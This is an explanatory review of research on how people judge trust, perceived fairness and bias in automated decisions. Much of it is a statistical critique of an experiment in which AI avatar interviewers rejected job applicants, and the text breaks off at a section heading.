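# Trust and perceived fairness as separate judgements of automated decisions

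## What do people rate when they rate trust, fairness and bias?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or recommends to a human who then decides. Employers use these systems to shortlist applicants, lenders to grant loans, courts to decide on bail and public agencies to allocate benefits. Researchers mostly study people's opinions of them with questionnaires, usually asking respondents whether they trust the system, whether it treated people fairly and whether it was biased.

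Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use the terms "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The papers used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, although only about a tenth of them were specifically about trust.

Suppose a 57-year-old woman applies for a customer support job, and a screening program scores her application and rejects it. She has worked in places that use the same program and thinks it usually picks good staff. She also thinks it marks down people her age, and that this is unfair. Her two views may well influence each other (fairness heuristic theory, for one, holds that people use fairness to judge whom to trust), but they don't contradict each other. If a questionnaire asks only whether she trusts the system, she has to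 combine both views in one number, and nobody who reads it can tell them apart.

### Trust and the beliefs behind it

Much of the research starts from a definition that *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gave for relations between people in organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can watch or control them. Taking the risk is a separate, later step. Predictability isn't enough for trust. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they don't volunteer the news. Likewise, the rejected applicant could be quite sure how the program will score her next application and be no more willing to let it make decisions about her career.

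Reliance is behaviour, such as whether people accept, follow, choose or override a system's decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. A job applicant, for example, has to use a screening program if the employer accepts applications no other way. Mayer and colleagues made a similar point earlier about employees, who may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any misconduct. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of trust unless the users had another option.

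Mayer and colleagues base trust on three beliefs about the party to be trusted, which later researchers call trustworthiness beliefs. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a person can trust a program to check qualifications but not to judge character. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. A firm that pursues profit at any cost, even if it does so consistently, lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which affects how much they trust at first and how they interpret the evidence.

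The three beliefs can vary independently. The applicant rates the program's ability as high and its integrity as low, and she has no particular reason to think that software an employer bought would act in her interest. How these beliefs combine to produce trust is less clear. Mayer and colleagues asked how low one belief can fall before a person stops trusting, and left the question to later research.

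Field evidence supports the model. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, studied employees' trust in top management over 14 months, including a nine-month quasi-experiment (a comparison without full random assignment). A more acceptable appraisal system raised trust by changing employees' beliefs about management's ability, benevolence and integrity. But these employees were judging human managers, and the 1995 definition covers only a party that the truster sees as acting with volition. Whether a screening program qualifies is debatable. Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless used the same questions about ability, integrity and benevolence with people who received shortlists of job applicants from either a human colleague or an automated system.

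### Fairness, bias and getting what one wanted

Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, opens a survey of four decades of research with two questions people ask about a decision, "Was that good?" and "Was that fair?", and reports that hundreds of studies have found the answers to be distinct. The first question concerns outcome favourability, meaning whether the person got what they wanted. A rejected applicant has an unfavourable outcome, but she might still call it fair if a better candidate got the job. Someone who gets in through favouritism has a favourable outcome and may privately think it unfair. An experiment in which some participants win and others lose can therefore easily measure disappointment rather than perceived fairness. Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep Bias*, dealt with this by rejecting every participant after a mock job interview with an AI interviewer.

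Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire, which later studies of automated decisions have adapted, divides perceived fairness into four kinds. Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome, judged by a rule that suits the situation. For a job the rule is usually equity, meaning that rewards match contributions, while for a welfare payment it may be need. Procedural justice is the fairness of the process, meaning whether people could put their case and whether the rules were consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to correction. Interpersonal justice concerns respect and politeness. Informational justice concerns whether explanations are honest and sufficient. The applicant might say that the rejection didn't match her record (distributive), that her age counted when it shouldn't have (procedural), that the email was polite (interpersonal) and that nobody told her why she was rejected (informational).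 Some research, such as *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), merges the last two kinds into interactional justice.

Colquitt tested whether the four kinds of fairness are distinct using confirmatory factor analysis, which compares how well different groupings of the questions fit the pattern of answers. In two independent samples, four groups fitted better than one, two or three. Psychologists call evidence that two questionnaires measure different things discriminant validity. The four kinds are still far from independent. In studies that use the 2001 questionnaire, Colquitt reports correlations in the .50s between distributive and procedural justice, in the .60s between procedural and informational justice and between interpersonal and informational justice, and around .40 for the other pairs. A correlation of .55 means that two scores share about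 30% of their variation, so a cue could change one and not the other, and a single "fairness" average may hide which kind changed.

Perceived bias is narrower than any of these. It is the belief that a group trait such as ethnicity, gender or age influenced the treatment or the outcome. People can think a decision unfair without seeing bias in it, for example if a program couldn't open an applicant's file and scored it as blank, as it would have done for anyone. They can also see bias in a decision without thinking it unfair. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants read about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups, one that favoured historically privileged groups, one that treated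 everyone alike, or one described without saying how it treated groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups as positively as the one that treated everyone alike, while conservatives rated it as negatively as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, racial minorities approved of the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups, and the dominant racial group did not.

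These readers disagreed about whether it was fair for group membership to affect the recommendations. They could hardly have disagreed about whether it did, because the text had told them all so outright. But the text never named the groups, and Lima and colleagues found that participants had different ideas of who is marginalised, if anyone, so some of the disagreement may be about who benefited.

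### Demographic parity and other computed measures

Computer scientists use the word "fairness" for properties that they calculate from a system's outputs, with no respondent involved. Demographic parity is one of the simplest. It holds when members of a protected group have the same probability of a positive outcome as everyone else, and a ratio shows how far a system is from it:

$$\text{parity ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the protected group}}{\text{selection rate of the comparison group}}$$

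Suppose 200 younger and 100 older people apply, and the program shortlists 60 of the younger applicants and 18 of the older ones. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's is 0.6. If the program shortlisted 30 older applicants, the ratio would be 1 and the program would satisfy demographic parity. But it could do this by scoring the younger applicants on merit and picking the older ones at random, and a well-qualified older applicant who wasn't picked would have good reason to complain.

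Some other computed measures require equal selection rates only among people who are alike on legitimate criteria. Others compare errors, such as how often the system turns down suitable people in each group. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, cite a review that listed 20 such definitions, and note that many of them can't hold at the same time. In their own study, respondents in a German panel survey rated the fairness of hypothetical automated decisions and explained their ratings in their own words. Szafran and Bach sorted 3,697 of these explanations into 23 considerations, most of which a selection rate doesn't measure. They grouped the considerations under four themes: the human elements of decision-making, the shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI and the properties of AI.

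Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system can pass a formal fairness test and still seem unjust to the people it affects. They have not yet tested the framework they propose. They see an affinity between demographic parity and distributive justice, because in both, group membership should make no difference to outcomes. The affinity seems loose, because equity compares a person's outcome with that person's contribution, and a selection rate contains no information about contributions. An applicant also sees only the decision about her, and would need the employer's records to calculate a selection rate.

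### Who answers the questions

The review *The future of artificial intelligence at work* separates decision-makers from "second parties", whom the decisions target, and "third parties", who observe the effects. In hiring, the decision-maker is a professional who uses the system's advice, such as a recruiter. The second party, or decision subject, is the applicant. The third party is an onlooker, such as a member of the public who reads about the system in a survey.

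Trust means something different for a recruiter, an applicant and an onlooker. A recruiter who trusts a hiring program risks a bad hire but can usually override the program, while an applicant risks not getting the job and usually can't. An onlooker risks nothing directly, so their willingness to be vulnerable is hypothetical. The meaning of benevolence also depends on who is rating. When Langer and colleagues asked whether the system would consider "my interests", the respondents were playing recruiters, so a program could score very well because it serves the employer at the applicants' expense.

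Many participants are also only playing a role. Of the 121 people in Langer and colleagues' final sample, 93% studied psychology and 24% had some experience of selecting applicants. The people Lau and colleagues rejected were online participants who received a fixed fee and had no real job to lose. Their answers still have some value, but people with something at stake may not answer in the same way.

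The table sets typical questionnaire items side by side, most of them from these two studies.

| Judgement | Typical item | Who answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | I would strongly rely on the automated system | Professional | Langer and colleagues |
| Trust | Rate the interviewer from "unreliable" (1) to "reliable" (7) | Decision subject | Lau and colleagues |
| Ability | The automated system has the competency to consider all important information | Professional | Langer and colleagues |
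| Integrity | The automated system makes unbiased decisions | Professional | Langer and colleagues |
| Benevolence | The automated system would consider my interests | Professional | Langer and colleagues |
| Reliance | Do you accept this preselection? (yes or no) | Professional | Langer and colleagues |
| Distributive justice | The decision was appropriate for how I performed in the interview | Decision subject | Lau and colleagues |
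| Procedural justice | The procedures used to evaluate me were fair | Decision subject | Lau and colleagues |
| Interpersonal justice | The AI interviewer treated me with respect | Decision subject | Lau and colleagues |
| Informational justice | The employer gave me an honest and sufficient explanation | Decision subject | Illustrative wording |
| Perceived bias | I felt disadvantaged in this interview because of my background | Decision subject | Lau and colleagues |

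In practice, the labels overlap. Lau and colleagues include the item about respect in their procedural justice score, although it matches Colquitt's definition of interpersonal justice, and the integrity item about unbiased decisions is close to a fairness item. Two studies that both report on "procedural justice" or "trustworthiness" may have used rather different questions.

### The statistics

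Experiments on these judgements typically show different groups of people different versions of a system and compare their average ratings. Rating scales vary between questions. Lau and colleagues measured trust from 1 to 7 and fairness from 1 to 5, so a half-point drop covers more of the fairness scale. To make such results comparable, researchers can use the standardised difference, often written *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. If one group averages 3.4 for fairness, another averages 3.0, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5 the groups still overlap heavily, with about 69% of the higher group scoring above the lower group's average.

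Partial eta squared, written η²ₚ, expresses the size of an effect as a share of variation. It takes the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for and divides it by that variation plus whatever the design leaves unexplained:

$$\eta^2_p = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

*SS* stands for sum of squares, the usual measure of variation. Values of η²ₚ look small even when the effect isn't. With two equal groups, an η²ₚ of .01 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2, and .06 to about 0.5. Langer and colleagues found more trust in the human colleague than in the automated system in the first of their twelve tasks, with an η²ₚ of .15. That is roughly a *d* of 0.84, a large effect.

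An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a news story about age bias lowers fairness ratings from 3.8 to 2.6 among older readers and from 3.8 to 3.5 among younger readers. The effect is 1.2 points for older readers and 0.3 points for younger readers, and the interaction is the difference between these effects, 0.9 points.

Researchers call a result statistically significant when data at least as extreme would be unlikely (by convention, less than 5% likely) if there were no true effect. A non-significant result often means that the study was too small to tell whether there was an effect. For example, if 50 people see a cue, 50 don't, and their trust differs by a *d* of 0.15, the difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.24 to 0.54, which includes both no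 effect and a medium-sized one. Before collecting data, Langer and colleagues calculated that they would need 148 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups with an η²ₚ of .04, but after exclusions they had 121.

Averaging can also hide an effect. In that first task, the overall trustworthiness score, which combined ability, integrity and benevolence, was almost identical for the human and the system (*p* = .92). Participants rated the system lower on ability (η²ₚ = .21) but higher on integrity (η²ₚ = .10), and the two differences cancelled out.

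In a dissociation, a cue changes one judgement and leaves another unchanged, or changes it much less. A significant drop in fairness and a non-significant drop in trust don't establish a dissociation. If fairness fell by 0.5 standard deviations and trust by 0.3, the first drop might be significant and the second not, even though the 0.2 difference between them was well within the range of chance. Showing that fairness moved more than trust requires a test of the interaction between the cue and the type of judgement (trust or fairness).

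## Can applicants trust an AI interviewer and still see bias in its decision?

The most direct evidence comes from a mock job interview that Lau and colleagues ran in July 2025. The interviewer was a photorealistic avatar that did or didn't share the applicant's race and gender. Applicants trusted it about equally in every case. But after it rejected them, how much ethnic bias they saw and how fair they found the outcome depended on whether the avatar matched them. Lau and colleagues concluded that an avatar's identity affects judgements of fairness and bias more than it affects trust. They may be right, but they asked about trust before the rejection and about fairness and bias after it, so timing could explain the difference.

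### How the experiment worked

Lau and colleagues recruited 228 people in the UK, Germany and the US through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They excluded 13 because of technical faults or because the person didn't fit the design, which covered only women and men who described themselves as black or white. Of the remaining 215 people, 51 met an avatar that matched them on both race and gender, 54 met one that matched on race only, 57 on gender only, and 53 on neither. The researchers assigned people at random, apart from an adjustment that kept the groups similar in size.

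There were four avatars: a black man, a black woman, a white man and a white woman, all in professional dress, with the same background and voice settings. They came from the library of HeyGen, a company that makes synthetic video presenters. HeyGen also gave the researchers free usage credits, and Lau and colleagues state that it had no role in the design or analysis. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the avatar's lines during the conversation, so the avatar could greet people by name and follow up on short answers. The session ran in this order:

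1. Participants answered questions about their background and their general beliefs about fairness.
2. They had an interview of about three minutes for a customer support job, with four main questions, such as how they would handle a frustrated customer.
3. They rated their trust in the interviewer and answered three questions about accepting AI interviews.
4. They clicked a button to see the hiring decision, and a pre-recorded video of the same avatar politely rejected them without giving a reason.
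5. They rated procedural justice (seven items), distributive justice (four items) and perceived bias (four items), and reported how they felt about the decision. They also identified the avatar's race and gender, and about 95% of these answers were as intended.

The trust scale came from *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024). People rate an AI agent on 7-point scales between 27 pairs of opposites. Eighteen pairs, such as "incompetent" and "competent", measure cognitive trust, and nine, such as "ignoring" and "caring", measure affective trust. All of them describe the agent, so they measure beliefs about its trustworthiness more directly than willingness to rely on it. One of the acceptance questions, about how comfortable people would feel if an AI interviewer assessed them in a real job application, is closer to measuring that willingness. Lau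 and colleagues report the answers by the avatar's race, but not by whether the avatar matched the applicant.

### Results by matching condition

| Measure | When | Scale | Averages | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (all 27 pairs) | After the interview, before the rejection | 1 to 7 | 5.44 to 5.53 across the four conditions | .509 or higher |
| Perceived ethnic bias | After the rejection | 1 to 5 | Different race 2.19, same race 1.82 | .027 |
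| Distributive justice | After the rejection | 1 to 5 | No match 2.90, gender match 2.64, racial match 2.62, full match 2.92 | .030 |
| Focal attention to the avatar's face | During the interview | Index *K* | Different race 0.43, same race 0.35 | .029 |
| Positive wording of answers | During the interview | −1 to 1 | No match 0.17, gender match 0.20, racial match 0.23, full match 0.18 | .038 |

For distributive justice and wording, the *p*-value is for the interaction between racial match and gender match. Neither kind of match had a significant effect on its own.

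The result for ethnic bias comes from a single question, which asked whether the applicant's ethnicity may have influenced how the AI interviewer treated them. On this scale 2 means "disagree" and 3 means "neutral", so even people with an interviewer of another race disagreed on average. Some of them probably did see bias, since individual answers varied a lot (the standard deviation was 1.23), but the averages don't show how many. Racial mismatch made people somewhat less sure there was no bias, which is a much weaker finding than "applicants saw bias".

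Participants who fully matched the interviewer and those with no match gave almost the same rating for distributive justice, while those with a partial match found the outcome less fair. This is odd because social identity theory, which holds that people favour members of their own group, would predict the highest rating for a full match and the lowest for no match. The pattern also fits poorly with the bias result. People with no match had an interviewer of another race, the condition that raised perceived bias, yet they rated the outcome about as fair as people with a full match did. Timing can't explain this discrepancy, because participants answered both sets of questions after the rejection. If it holds up in another sample, it would be a separation between perceived bias and distributive justice, different from the one in the paper's conclusion.

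Lau and colleagues give no finding for procedural justice, although they measured it with seven items and report that the items formed a reliable scale. They also give none for the bias scale as a whole or for the question about gender bias. The procedural justice result matters most, because an interviewer that treats people differently by race breaks a rule of fair procedure, and one of the seven items states that the AI interviewer "was unbiased in its evaluation". The bias result would look much stronger if racial mismatch also lowered ratings of procedural justice; otherwise, the claim about fairness would apply only to distributive justice.

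The gaze and wording results come from the interview, before anyone knew the decision. The index *K* compares how long the eyes rest on a spot with how far they jump next, so a higher value means longer looks and shorter jumps. The 152 people for whom Lau and colleagues had usable webcam data looked at a face of another race in a more focused way. This shows that they noticed the difference, but not that they were suspicious, since people tend to look at faces of other races differently anyway. Software also scored how positive people's answers were in 203 transcripts. The people with a partial match, who would later find the outcome least fair, spoke slightly more positively than the others. The differences are at most 0.06 on a scale two points wide, and Lau and colleagues treat them with caution.

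### Trust did vary with the avatar's own race

Matching made no difference to trust. Black avatars scored higher than white avatars for cognitive trust (5.64 against 5.28, *p* = .020), but the avatar's race had no significant effect on affective trust. People who met a black avatar were also more willing to have another AI interview (4.07 against 3.70 out of 5) and more comfortable with an AI assessing them in a real application (3.83 against 3.37).

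So the trust scale was sensitive enough to detect an effect of identity when there was one, which makes it harder to attribute the lack of a matching effect on trust to a bad questionnaire. But this result also limits Lau and colleagues' broader claim that fairness and bias judgements are more sensitive to identity cues than trust is. The gap in cognitive trust between black and white avatars is about 0.35 standard deviations, while the gap in perceived bias between mismatched and matched avatars is about 0.31. The claim therefore applies to matching at most, and the paper doesn't test whether the avatar's own race affected bias or fairness ratings.

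The study also used only one face for each combination of race and gender. The black male avatar scored 5.79 for cognitive trust and the white male avatar 5.18, perhaps only because the first had a friendlier face. Min, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How do avatar characteristics affect applicants' interactional justice perceptions*, found that a warm, cheerful appearance, combined with an emotionally expressive style and informative feedback, raised ratings of interpersonal and informational justice.

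This is less of a problem for the matching results, because every face appears in every condition. The white male avatar is a full match for a white man, a racial match for a white woman, a gender match for a black man and no match for a black woman. If that face is unusually likeable, it should raise all four averages by roughly the same amount, unless one group of applicants reacts to it differently.

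"Racial mismatch" combines white applicants who met a black interviewer with black applicants who met a white one. The black applicants may have more reason to suspect bias, given the evidence Lau and colleagues cite that employers call back fewer black applicants than equally qualified white ones. The whole effect could come from one group. The paper doesn't report the two groups separately, and with about 55 people in each, the comparison would be very imprecise.

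### The rejection came between the questions

Lau and colleagues measured trust only once, so their data can't show whether it changed after applicants were rejected, but publicity for the study reported that it did. *How Fair Does AI Seem in Job Interviews?* (2026), a news item from MCML, a Munich research centre to which two of the authors belong, reported that applicants mostly trust the avatars, "but only until they receive a rejection". The Technical University of Munich's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color* likewise described trust as high before the rejection and then added "That changed".

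Trust may have stayed high after the rejection, or it may have fallen by the same amount in every condition. Either way, matching would have affected perceived bias and fairness but not trust, as the paper concludes. Or trust may have fallen further among people whose interviewer was of another race, in which case both trust and perceived bias would have varied with matching. Theory gives some reason to expect this. *Knowing how personnel selection algorithms compare with human recruiters*, a study of selection software, proposes that people judge an algorithm's trustworthiness partly by how it treats groups that have traditionally faced discrimination. If so, people who begin to suspect bias should also trust the system less.

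Participants also gave no bias or justice ratings before the rejection, when they couldn't yet have judged the outcome but could have judged the treatment. The only rating of the interviewer's fairness from that point is one item on the trust scale, the pair "unfair" and "fair", which Shang and colleagues count as part of cognitive trust. If people with a mismatched interviewer had already rated it as less fair, fairness would have differed from the rest of the trust scale at the same moment, and the case for a real separation would be much stronger. If this item showed as little difference as the others, timing would seem the likelier explanation. Lau and colleagues publish only the averages for the whole scale and its two halves, but they must have the responses to each item.

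An earlier experiment shows how people rate an interviewer's fairness when they haven't been rejected. In *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!*, Biswas, Jung and colleagues (2024) had 218 people in the US and UK take a screening interview for a similar customer support job. The experiment used six avatars, which were black or white and female, male or non-binary. Software chose each reply from recorded video clips, so the conversation was less flexible than in the later study. There was no hiring decision, and participants rated the interviewer only at the end.

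The avatar's race and gender had no detectable effect on perceived fairness (*p* = .92) or any of the other ratings, but participants' own race did affect perceived fairness. On a 7-point scale, the average fairness rating was 6.09 among black men, 5.94 among black women, 5.50 among white men and 5.28 among white women. Biswas and colleagues attributed much of this difference to social presence and perception, a score for how warm, competent and socially present the interviewer seemed. Black men scored the interviewer higher on this measure than other participants did, while white women and white men scored it lower.

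Without a rejection, then, fairness ratings were high and didn't seem to depend on the avatar's identity, much like trust ratings in the later experiment. That makes the timing explanation somewhat more plausible. But Biswas and colleagues didn't measure trust or test whether a match between avatar and applicant mattered. Matching could matter even when the avatars' average ratings are equal, for example if black applicants preferred black interviewers and white applicants preferred white ones by the same amount. Their sample was also only large enough to detect effects of about medium size or larger, and Lau and colleagues found smaller effects.

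### Chance and sample size

The flat trust result is only as informative as the sample allows. In the test of racial matching, 110 people had an interviewer of another race and 105 had one of their own. The smallest difference that such a study has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly

$$d_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{110} + \frac{1}{105}} \approx 0.38$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the square root from the sizes of the two groups. The standard deviation of the trust scores was a little over 1, so 0.38 standard deviations is about 0.4 points on the 7-point scale.

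The effect on perceived bias was smaller than this, at 0.37 points, or 0.31 standard deviations (the standard deviation was about 1.18). If racial mismatch had also lowered trust by 0.31 standard deviations, about a third of a point, the study would have had only about a 63% chance of detecting it.

The trust averages differed by no more than 0.09 points, so matching is unlikely to have had a large effect on trust before the rejection. But a 95% confidence interval around an effect of zero would run from about −0.27 to 0.27 standard deviations, which overlaps a lot with the interval for the bias effect, about 0.05 to 0.58.

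The conclusion needs a test of whether mismatch affected perceived bias more than it affected trust. Lau and colleagues don't report one, but their averages allow a rough version. Suppose the effect on trust was zero. If people's trust and bias answers were unrelated, the difference between that and the effect of 0.31 on bias would have a *p*-value of about .11. If the answers correlated at .5, with less trust going with more perceived bias, the *p*-value would be about .02, because the comparison then removes differences between people that affect both answers. The difference becomes significant once the correlation reaches about .3. The paper doesn't give the correlation, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether there was a dissociation, even setting aside the timing problem.

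The results include at least 36 tests, counting each main effect and interaction separately, and seven had *p*-values below .05. Chance alone would produce about two, so it's unlikely that all seven are flukes. But their *p*-values all lie between .019 and .040. If they all reflected real effects of around 0.31 standard deviations, about 60% of them should be below .01. Three of the seven are overlapping ratings of the same avatars, so they aren't seven independent pieces of evidence, but the pattern of *p*-values is still a reason to want a replication. A standard correction (Bonferroni's) for the 15 tests of matching on trust, bias and distributive justice would require a *p*-value below about .003, and .027 and .030 are both well above that.

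The choice of test is a smaller worry. For most of these results, Lau and colleagues used the aligned rank transform, which adjusts the ratings and converts them to ranks before testing each effect. In *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, Tsandilas and Casiez found in simulations that the method gives too many false positives with 5- and 7-point ratings, and they recommend that researchers stop using it. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a review of statistics in human–computer interaction, also finds that the method's assumptions don't suit ordinal ratings, which put answers in order without fixing the distance between them. The choice probably didn't matter much here, because ordinary tests calculated from the published averages and standard deviations give *p*-values of about .02 for ethnic bias and .04 for distributive justice.

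### Realism, scrutiny and other explanations

Lau and colleagues suggest that the avatars' professional realism kept trust high. They think controlled expressions, formal dress and natural conversation made the interviewer so credible that its race and gender had no further effect on trust, and that the rejection then made people look more closely at who had judged them. To explain why partial matches did worst, they cite earlier research in which people with mixed identity cues attracted more scrutiny.

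Some participants commented on the realism, and one hadn't realised that an AI could nod and respond to pauses as a human would. But everyone in the study met a realistic avatar, so there is no less realistic one to compare it with. Everyone was also rejected. This was a sensible control for outcome favourability, but without successful applicants for comparison, the study can't show that the rejection caused the scrutiny.

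*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the realism explanation. In the study, a voice-only AI interviewed 15 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, about their use of AI tools, and a human researcher then asked them about the experience. The bot was a clumsy interviewer. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns in which it asked something contained more than one. Participants' trust depended on how much seemed to be at stake and on what they inferred about the organiser from the use of AI, not on how well the bot conversed.

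If that is true more widely, trust in the job interview experiment may have been high in every condition because nobody had a real job to lose. But the comparison is loose, because Zhang and colleagues interviewed few people and didn't mention hiring to them. The participants who brought up job interviews were therefore imagining how they would react.

The wording of the interview may also have contributed. Lau and colleagues instructed the avatar to keep a "supportive and motivational tone", and then had it reject everyone without giving a reason. One participant wrote that the interviewer had called their answers good and that the rejection came as a surprise. People who are encouraged and then rejected without explanation have to find a reason themselves, and when the interviewer is visibly of another race, ethnic bias is one possible reason. This would produce the scrutiny that Lau and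 colleagues describe even if realism had no effect. The scrutiny might therefore shrink if the employer explained the decision, though the study didn't test that.

What happens after a rejection seems to matter to applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which a human manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation.

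### Other hiring studies that measured both judgements

In other recent hiring research, trust and perceived fairness have tended to rise and fall together. Babaee and Shank (2025), in *Trust and Procedural Justice Mediate the Effects of AI Hiring*, used an experimental survey to compare students' responses to hiring by AI and hiring by people. The students considered the AI process less trustworthy and less just, and they were less interested in applying. Replacing people with software is a much broader cue than changing a face. It gives applicants reasons to doubt both the system's competence and its fairness, so it's not surprising that both ratings fell. A narrower cue could still affect only one of them.

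*Let's Get You Hired* (2025) describes a test of an AI recruitment system that explained hiring decisions to job seekers and advised them on what to improve. The job seekers' ratings of fairness and trust correlated at .52 (*p* = .018), a moderately strong link. But the *p*-value implies a sample of only about 20 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8.

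## Why are trust and fairness expected to go together, and when do they?

People usually can't see a decision-maker's motives, but they can see how it treats them. Several theories hold that people take fair treatment as evidence that they can trust the decision-maker, and the experiments are mostly consistent with this. When people get the outcome they wanted, or when a task seems suited to a machine, trust and perceived fairness tend to rise together, though not always by the same amount. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that trust and fairness are a single judgement, because a favourable outcome raises nearly every rating researchers collect.

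### Fairness as a sign of trustworthiness

The psychologists Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos developed fairness heuristic theory to explain how people deal with authorities, such as managers, when they aren't sure whether to trust them. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, apply the theory to decisions by AI. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Putting effort into an organisation brings people standing and a sense of belonging, but it also exposes them to exploitation.
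2. To decide how much effort to put in, they need to know whether those in charge will take advantage of them, and they rarely have direct evidence.
3. They do have some evidence of how those in charge treat people, so they form a general impression of fairness from whatever is available and easy to interpret.
4. They then use that impression as a shortcut. If the authority seems fair, they assume that it is trustworthy, and they cooperate and accept its decisions, including disappointing ones.

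On this account, people infer whether to trust a decision-maker from how fair it seems, rather than judging trust separately, so a cue that lowers perceived fairness should also lower trust. The inference should matter most when people know little else about the decision-maker and have a lot to lose. Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010), in *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects*, argue that unfair procedures reduce trust particularly when the authority has a lot of power over people. Grootelaar and Van den Bos (2018), in *How litigants in Dutch courtrooms come to trust judges*, similarly argue that the link between procedural justice and trust in judges varies with litigants' concerns about the outcome.

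The theory is about people deciding whether to keep investing in a relationship, and someone who applies for a job once and is rejected has little further investment to consider. A screening program otherwise seems a good candidate for the inference, since an applicant knows almost nothing about it and it can keep her from getting the job.

First impressions may also matter less for applicants than for employees. In *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments*, Lind, Kray and Thompson (2001) varied whether and when a supervisor denied people the chance to explain themselves during a series of work periods. Early treatment affected fairness judgements and acceptance of the supervisor's authority more than later treatment did, but only among people whom the researchers had led to identify with the work group. Most applicants are outsiders, so a pleasant interview might do little to offset a later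 rejection that seems unfair.

A second way fairness can lead to trust is through integrity, one of the three beliefs on which Mayer and colleagues base trust. Most people think a decision-maker should treat like cases alike. If they learn that a program does so, they have reason to rate its integrity higher, which should increase their trust. Questionnaires that count unbiased decisions towards integrity, as Langer and colleagues' did, build in part of this link. Higher perceived integrity can also fail to increase trust, because an unbiased program may still be bad at picking staff.

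Trust can also influence perceived fairness. Someone who already trusts a manager will tend to assume that an odd decision was fair. Colquitt and Rodell (2011), in *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, studied people's views of their supervisors over time and found that perceived fairness and beliefs about trustworthiness each influenced the other. Temple University describes a model by Brian Holtz, a management researcher there, in which people form trust in someone before dealing with them directly, and that trust then shapes how fair they find the person's conduct.

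Prior trust may also affect which experiences people react to most strongly. Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015) found in three studies that people with high trust in an authority reacted especially badly when a poor outcome came with an unfair procedure, while people with low trust reacted especially well when a good outcome came with a fair one. Both groups reacted strongly when the experience contradicted their expectations.

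All of this research on how trust and fairness influence each other is about human authorities. If the findings also apply to software, the two should correlate strongly in almost any survey, whichever judgement people form first.

### Fairness in official guidance on trustworthy AI

Official guidance also ties fairness to trust, but mostly by definition. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI list diversity, non-discrimination and fairness as one of seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". NIST, the US standards agency, includes fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 risk management framework. These lists describe what a system must be like to deserve trust. By that standard, a hiring program that discriminates against older people isn't trustworthy, even if every applicant trusts it.

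Both bodies also expect trustworthy systems to help win public trust. They offer this claim about attitudes as a reason for the guidance but don't test it. It could easily be wrong in particular cases, because applicants may not be able to tell that a system is fair, or may care more about how well it works.

In a field experiment, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested a small version of the claim with 329 students at a German university whose courses were handing out topics for presentations and projects. The students entered their preferences online. In some courses the lecturer said that an AI would allocate the topics, and in others that the lecturer would, although the same simple algorithm always did it. In about half of the courses the lecturer also said twice that the process was fair, and a note at the start of the survey repeated this.

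The assurance made almost no difference. On 5-point scales, students who heard it gave average ratings of about 3.8 for fairness and 4.0 for trust, compared with about 3.7 and 3.9 among the others. The Bayes factor for each rating was 0.19, meaning that the data were about five times as likely if the assurance had no effect as if it had one. Whether students thought an AI or a lecturer had made the decision made no detectable difference either.

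This isn't strong evidence against the policy assumption, because the students already trusted the process and had little reason to suspect that a topic allocation was unfair. It does suggest that merely calling a process fair won't achieve much. Esch, Fares and colleagues also distinguish the two meanings of trustworthiness. They warn that students' positive attitudes don't amount to an endorsement of a system, and that a university still has to check it against criteria such as the EU group's.

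### Getting the preferred outcome

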